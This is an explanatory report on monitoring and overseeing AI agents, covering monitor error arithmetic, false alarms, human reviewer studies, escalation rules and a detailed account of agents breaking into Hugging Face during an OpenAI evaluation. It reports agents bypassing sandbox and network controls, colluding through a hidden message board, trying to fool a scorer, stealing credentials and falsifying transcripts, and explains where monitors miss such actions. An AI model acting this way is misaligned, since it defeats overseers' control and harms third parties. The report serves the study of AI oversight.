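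Auto mode's classifier has even less evidence about causes, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's messages or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could notice that mistake by reading the classifier's reasons, but not from the word "allow" alone.

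### The arithmetic of layers

Two monitors can work side by side, so that either can raise an alarm, or one can filter the other's flags, so that an alarm needs both. Suppose monitor A misses 30% of harmful actions and flags 2% of harmless ones, while monitor B misses 20% and flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
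|---|---|---|
| A alone | 30% | 2% |
| B alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either can raise an alarm | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9% |
| Both must flag | 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 44% | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% |

Running a second monitor alongside the first catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. If 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, monitors A and B running side by side would catch 47 of them and raise about 690 false alarms. If B instead checked only the actions A flagged, they would catch 28 and raise about 10 false alarms. The choice depends partly on how many alerts the company's staff can review.

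Anthropic tested auto mode's two-stage filter on real actions. The quick first check missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test it on, so the 17% figure could be off by several percentage points.

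These errors add up over a run, as they do with lists of permitted actions. If the error rate is 0.4% per action and the errors are independent, about 7.7% of harmless 20-action runs would include at least one mistaken block, though the agent can continue after a block.

#### Failures that the layers share

The 6% figure assumes that both monitors can see every harmful action. If 10% of harmful actions never reach the log, both will miss all of those, and the combined miss rate becomes

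0.10 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 15.4%

A third monitor that missed 20% of the logged actions would reduce this to about 11%, but no number of monitors reading the same log could get it below 10%. Toyoda and colleagues found five action paths that bypass controls placed anywhere above the kernel, so adding controls does not necessarily close the gap either.

Monitors can also miss the same actions because they judge the evidence in similar ways. If A misses 30% of harmful actions and B misses 20% overall but 60% of those that A misses, the combined miss rate is 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%, three times the 6% expected if their misses were independent. The company would have paid for a second monitor that lowered the miss rate by only two percentage points compared with B alone.

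Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures that can be used to estimate how often an automated check and a human reviewer miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands and the testers blocked 143, including only six that auto mode had allowed. Both therefore blocked 137, and neither blocked 110. If their errors had been independent, about 100 would have gone unblocked, slightly fewer than the actual number.

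The testers caught about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked, so they helped least where a second check would have been most useful. The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers protecting their own code might do better.

Different kinds of monitor may complement each other. In 11 of Im's human-labelled runs, the agent changed the database when the company's policy required it to refuse. GPT-4.1 approved nine of these runs, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol approved six. When given the policy document, Sol caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. A simple rule that checked whether the agent had made a change when none was due caught all 11 and rejected only two of the 55.

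The rule had an advantage because it was given advance information about whether each task called for a change. It also missed 25 runs in which the agent should have made a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. An auditor model could catch some of these, though Im did not test the rule and an auditor together.

### Monitoring whole sequences at OpenAI

An agent that works for days is at greater risk of causing harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods.

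In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The model found instructions in the benchmark to publish results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and got around restrictions on outside access to follow them. In another case, it got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. It stated this purpose in its comments and reasoning, so the evidence was available to any monitor that read them.

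OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the evidence and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. For the invoice agent, a similar monitor might flag a run that collected a supplier's bank details, changed them and then paid an invoice, even if the company permitted each step.

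To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end if it had not timed out. Another company might have rated that as more severe. OpenAI published no detection or false alarm rates, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the reruns, so the test is only weak evidence of how many such actions the monitor would catch.

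The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found flaws in the monitoring OpenAI had in place by 21 July, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

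By November, OpenAI was monitoring all its internal models that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how the stages of this monitoring worked in late October. Where probes made the first check, OpenAI sent the activity they flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest, to the next stage. Internal coding work and reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models skipped the probes and went directly to a reviewer model. The automated investigators could also run code in isolation to reconstruct what had happened.

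The random sample can help OpenAI estimate what the probes miss if the sample is large enough to include rare harmful runs and the reviewer recognises them.

Detection allows intervention only if the company can then stop the agent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model reached the live internet during training in September. The monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

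In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop a research job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the software running the model checks with this service before producing more output. After a monitor or person orders a stop, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests for output. Blocking output would prevent an invoice agent from requesting another payment, but would not recall one that the harness had already sent to the bank.

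## False alarms, escalation and the human reviewer

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a model quickly, but a person or program first has to decide which alarms justify a stop. This decision is hard because harmful runs are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones.

### How many alarms are real

Take the tuned monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested on workplace tasks, which caught 72.8% of harmful runs and flagged 5.9% of harmless ones. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful. A million runs then include 100 harmful ones, and the company should expect

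0.728 × 100 ≈ 73 real alarms

0.059 × 999,900 ≈ 59,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 800 is real. In general, if *D* is the detection rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of runs that are harmful, the chance that an alarm is real is

*Dp* / ( *Dp* + *F*(1 − *p*) )

The same monitor gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Harmful runs | Real alarms per million runs | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
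|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,280 | 58,410 | 1 in 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 728 | 58,941 | 1 in 82 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 58,994 | 1 in 811 |

Ignoring *p* when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness. In the example above, perfect detection would add only 27 real alarms per million runs. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 72.8/999,900, or about 0.007%, which is one false alarm per 14,000 harmless runs.

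It would also be hard to show that a monitor had reached that rate. Zhang and colleagues had 68 harmless runs in their main test. A company would need about 41,000 harmless runs with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true rate was 0.007% or lower.

A second stage of review can raise the share of alarms that are real because it checks only runs that have already been flagged, where one in 811 is harmful instead of one in 10,000. Suppose this stage confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 66 real alarms and 590 false ones remain, so about one in ten is now real, but seven more harmful runs are missed. The 1% figure may be too low, since the harmless runs that reach this stage have already triggered one monitor.

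The second reviewer could be another AI model, but that model may also raise too many false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models checking compliance work. Elaborate records of how the work was done made some models confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss more errors.

At 500 runs a day, the first stage would raise about 30 alarms a day at the invoice company, with about one real alarm every four weeks. If each took 40 seconds, the accounts manager could check them all in 20 minutes a day, but would find it harder to read the 800th alarm as carefully as the first.

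### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation might help the manager tell a real alarm from a false one. But experiments show that explanations can also make people less likely to notice a system's mistakes.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Those given the model's help saw the same prediction for each apartment, but only some saw the formula behind it. In the New York version, the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula corrected this error less than those who did not.

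The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and two of their experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the error. The formula also made no significant difference when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. The manager could try noting her own decision before she reads the auditor model's reasons, and having software highlight unusual features such as a new bank account.

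In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI model was about as accurate as an unaided person. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model 84%, while people who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88%, which was not a significant difference.

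That average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, which helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, since people who saw explanations did about 5% better on the model's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to rely on the model less.

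Bansal and colleagues also suggest why explanations had helped people in earlier experiments. The models in those experiments were usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the model improved their scores. An improvement of this kind is of little use to a company that employs a reviewer to catch the model's errors.

### Reviewing what an agent did

Those experiments tested single predictions, but the manager has to judge a series of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with an agent that finds information on the web. They built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence in the trace. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using both the new interface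 and an ordinary trace.

Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. One possible reason is that the interface put a green tick beside any requirement the agent's trace listed as met, even if it wasn't. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the higher confidence and similar accuracy resemble the results of the larger experiments.

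*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approvals given before an action, using tasks similar to the invoice agent's. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to the company's external auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and then asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

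Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. One interface contained the same facts as the full log but also showed how they were connected, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to an auditor.

| Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
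| Exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log and the user's instructions | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two interfaces.

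Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, because a manager whose last several hundred alarms were false has much less reason to look for trouble than the participants in this experiment, where half the requests were unsafe.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in 36 people working with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

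Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore cannot rely on its reviewers to report when they are unsure. The time spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had missed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

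A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Skill and feedback seemed to help. Beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of this. A company could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting harmful runs among the alarms and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. The planted runs would also make real harm seem more likely to reviewers.

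Another approach is to involve people while the agent works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that split its work into steps users could inspect and change. The 16 participants found errors that, according to the paper, a review afterwards would have missed. This could suit an accountant building one important spreadsheet with an agent, but nobody could follow 500 invoice runs a day this way.

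### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of care that comes from handling too many alerts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests for permission. A long record of approvals may therefore mean that the reviewer is tired or rushed, not that she trusts the agent.

Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do to the files. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it does not show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

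Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured human review more directly, and only about 14% of them blocked the dangerous command. The experiment cannot separate fatigue from inattention or lack of expertise, but it shows that a request for approval may provide little protection.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a monitor that sends more requests may provide less safety if each extra request makes the reviewer less careful. Suppose one monitor sends a reviewer 300 requests a day, including every harmful action, and she catches 40% of the harmful ones. Another sends only five requests a day, which include 70% of the harmful actions, and she catches 90% of those. The first monitor leads her to stop 40% of all harmful actions, and the second 63%. A company would have to measure these rates for its own staff, because the best number of requests depends on how quickly their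 attention declines.

Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its actions can affect, can reduce approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. A sandbox protects the company only if the company has set its limits correctly, and it is less useful for an invoice agent, whose job is to send money outside it.

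### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

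For most uses of remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee them, and to support those people. These duties will apply from the same postponed dates as the logging rules.

The main objection is that people often cannot do what the law asks of them. Telling reviewers about automation bias may not be enough, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew the automatic checks were limited and still missed most of the hidden defects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* goes further and argues that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Its proposals include deciding in advance which actions need approval and having a second person review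 the most consequential ones.

This objection is strongest against a company that thinks it has met its duty by appointing one person and giving her a stop button. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider could reasonably be expected to show that reviewers catch errors when they use its system. But the article sets no minimum detection rate and prescribes no test. Two providers could both claim to comply even if reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests on one system and 24% on the other.

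### Who may stop a system, and on what evidence

Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority, or moving to a stronger response. The evidence needed for a response should depend on what that response costs. If an alarm about a $14,200 payment has a one in 811 chance of being real, the expected loss from ignoring it is

$14,200 / 811 ≈ $17.50

Holding the payment for an hour probably costs less than the expected loss, so it is worthwhile even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Stopping all the agent's work for a day would probably cost more. If a second stage raises the chance that the alarm is real to one in ten, the expected loss rises to $1,420, which would justify a much more disruptive response.

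The company should settle these questions before an alarm arrives. Its escalation plan might look like this:

| Evidence | Who acts | How fast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment above $10,000 has no approval | The harness | Before the call runs | Hold the payment |
| The auditor model calls a run malicious | The harness, then the manager | At once, with a review within an hour | Pause the run |
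| Two runs pay the same unknown account | The manager or the engineer on duty | Within 15 minutes | Stop all payments |
| The agent has changed its own permissions | Anyone on duty | At once | Stop the agent and withdraw its access |

A plan also needs a default action for when nobody answers or the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's default for its most serious alerts is to pause the activity unless staff can quickly show that the alert is false. Without such a default, a run can continue while people investigate, as happened after one alert in the Hugging Face incident.

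#### Thresholds for an emergency

There is less agreement on when to escalate a problem outside the company. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They recommend that developers define escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

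Some laws set thresholds for reporting, but Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that these thresholds would miss important incidents. Those in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, mostly require harm to have occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. By then, the best chance to contain the stolen model may have passed. International health rules, by contrast, require notification of even a single case of a disease such as smallpox.

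Both AI laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time, so many small harms with the same cause may never reach a threshold. The invoice agent's early payments are a small example. EU rules for financial companies require them to add together related computer incidents with the same cause. For ongoing harms with no clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerated level and escalating when the rate or severity changes abnormally.

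The researchers who proposed the eight criteria tested them on ten incidents and variations of those incidents. The criteria escalated five incidents, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Since nobody has established the correct response to each incident, these results show how the criteria behave but not how accurate they are.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, propose warning levels for the risk as a whole. They look for seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. In shortened form, the levels are:

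| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or working use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in working use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different deployments or uses; two or more signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
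| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised; corrections ineffective; harm at scale |

These levels could give governments and developers a common vocabulary, but they are too loosely defined to serve as triggers. The table does not specify how many incidents count as "widespread", or whether a case must meet all the criteria for a level or only one. If measurable harm alone were enough, one damaging incident could move the world to level 4. It also does not specify a response to each level or who must act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

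They also warn that AI systems can act faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels people may have too little time to intervene after detection. In those cases, software would have to pause the system first, and people would then decide whether it could resume.

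## A test case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to. OpenAI's staff had received several warnings in the weeks before, so the incident tested both the company's monitoring tools and the people who acted on their output.

### What the agents did

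The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent ran in a sandbox without direct internet access but could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another on the package service, found ways onto the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among the 198.

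OpenAI also invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

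Many agents assumed in their written reasoning that ExploitGym's scorer would read their traces to check how they had solved each task, and they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. OpenAI already knew that models sometimes cheat on tests, but it had not foreseen that hundreds of agents it had meant to keep apart would organise to do so.

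### The warnings before the breach

A warning helps only if the system records the behaviour, a rule or monitor picks it out, somebody interprets it correctly, and somebody decides to act. Different steps failed at different times:

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not learn of the board or its significance | Interpretation and escalation |
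| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | The decision |
| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the package service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it | The rule, which fired late, and interpretation |
| 7 July | The findings of the previous two days | OpenAI resumed the evaluations | The decision |
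| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, as no alert reached staff | The rules and monitors |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving access rights | Staff began stopping the runs more than five hours later | The decision, which was slow |

Recording is not the main failure in any row. The records had gaps, but at each stage they contained enough evidence for someone to have acted.

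#### Late May: a finding that did not travel

The first agent left a message on the package service on 12 May, asking whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task. About two weeks later, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

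OpenAI's two reports do not say whom the team told. The team may not have recognised that the behaviour was serious, or it may have reported the behaviour to people who did not. Better detection would not have helped in either case, because staff had already seen the behaviour.

#### 27 June: a correct alert and a wrong decision

A port sweep is an attempt to contact many points on a network to see which respond. The tool detected one inside OpenAI's research systems, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

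The test itself may have made this decision easier, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, and a port sweep looks much less alarming there than it would from an agent that pays invoices. The responders knew what the agents were doing but not whether it was dangerous, which is the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described in 2010.

OpenAI would have lost some time and computing power by stopping the run. Letting it continue risked much more, though this was probably harder to see at the time. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before, and OpenAI describes no alert about that until July. OpenAI later adopted a rule that staff must pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. Under that rule, the run would probably have stopped if the system had rated the port sweep as serious.

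The responders' finding also seems not to have reached many other people. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board eight days later. Both accounts can be true if only the people who had handled the first alert knew the details.

#### 5 July: an alarm about a crash

The next alert came because the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The rule detected an effect, the crash, so it didn't depend on anyone having foreseen the message board. But it fired nine days after the agents gained administrator access, and it might not have fired at all if they had been less active.

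Responders investigating the incident found an unauthorised account and other changes, and concluded that the agents had full control of the service. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had identified and told the service's developer about the flaw. The rebuilt service started without the old messages.

These repairs dealt with the software but not the agents' reasons for attacking it. If the invoice agent had signed up for a direct debit, the company could cancel the debit and restart the agent, but the agent might then find another way to pay. Similarly, after OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. By that evening, they also had a new message board.

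### From the breach to the halt

OpenAI's chronology lists no alert to staff from then until 19 July. On 9 July, its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but OpenAI's account does not mention that they flagged the attempt to staff. The agent later found a way around the controls. When controls block an attempt without alerting anyone, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and staff may not know that it is trying.

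The traces contained plenty of evidence that an auditor model could have used, some of it explicit. One agent that declined to join the others wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking." But OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, although they covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs.

This gap in coverage is hard to justify. OpenAI had a reason to switch off classifiers that block hacking, since they would have prevented it from measuring how well the models could hack. But a monitor that only alerts staff would not have interfered with the measurement, and an agent with fewer restrictions needs closer monitoring.

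OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they could not establish the cause. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

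#### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving access rights for the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store, including credentials for the security tool itself, and took full control of one of the underlying machines. They solved their assigned task at 17:34.

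The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. None of OpenAI's monitors had raised an alarm about the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said the address of OpenAI's package service had appeared in its own investigation. Identifying the source of the breach therefore required records from both companies.

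OpenAI took longer to stop everything. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had since found still running.

### Would OpenAI's newer monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitor it had by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running in July. Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

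The claim is plausible, partly because so many agents were involved. More than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose a monitor catches only 5% of such runs and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of the first 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A monitor's errors are probably not independent when it reads similar reasoning from copies of the same model, so the true chance of detection could be lower. Success here would also be weak evidence that the monitor would catch a single agent, because in this calculation it would miss one acting alone 95% of the time.

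OpenAI says that it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's detection of the behaviour in the incident. A fairer test would use a monitor that nobody had adjusted after learning what to look for. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the comparison. ExploitGym involved at least tens of thousands of agents. For example, a false alarm rate of 2% across 20,000 runs would have produced about 400 false alarms alongside the real ones. A page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do on 27 June.

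The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in their pilot review add some doubt about how well monitoring works in practice. However, those flaws were in the system OpenAI had in July, which may differ from the one in OpenAI's counterfactual.

#### The production safeguards

OpenAI also says that the classifiers it uses as safeguards for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe. This is not very informative because the test asks for hacking, so the classifiers would presumably also flag an agent that did exactly what OpenAI wanted. They could have stopped the test, but staff could not have used them to tell which agents had left their assigned targets.

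In auto-review, a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions before the harness runs them. OpenAI applied it to recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not report how many runs it used. A live agent might also have tried something else after being blocked.

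OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with a production harness and its instructions. If this result holds up, changing the agents' instructions might have prevented more harm than any monitor. However, it does not show how well OpenAI would detect the agents that still misbehaved.

#### Which failures the new plans address

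OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This closes the gap that left the July runs unmonitored. For models of Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

It is also adding sensors to individual machines, as well as tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. A tripwire could be especially useful where harmful runs are rare, because harmless runs should almost never set it off. Its designers don't have to foresee how an agent will reach it, but they do have to put it somewhere a misbehaving agent is likely to go.

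OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run. The behaviour to escalate includes unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond.

Failures of interpretation are harder to fix with a rule. The late-May observation would now fit a category on the list, because OpenAI has learned what such coordination can lead to. The next unexpected behaviour may not fit any category, in which case the people who see it first will again have to recognise that it matters. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble this one.

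### What outside investigators could learn

The METR and Redwood investigation shows how much skilled people can learn from a detailed log when they have time to study it. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' raw reasoning, and the messages from the main board. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they reconstructed how the attack developed and how agents assigned work to one another. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack.

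The reasoning also helped them investigate motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, since many had already decided their tasks were impossible. This difference could affect the remedy, because hiding the solutions more securely would do little to stop an agent looking for a way to fool the scorer.

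#### Gaps in the record

Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and agents had also communicated in places that the message records did not cover. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that they had transcripts of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

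The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the researchers had to estimate these times. They could check their method against exact times for only 20 tool calls. A log with the timestamp fields that Kekatos and colleagues recommend would have saved the researchers this work and made their timeline more reliable.

They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

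#### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them in six days. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis, but the researchers could check only part of it.

The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

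GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie. Their count of agents on the board is probably more reliable than their accounts of individual motives, because the count rests largely on a simple text search.

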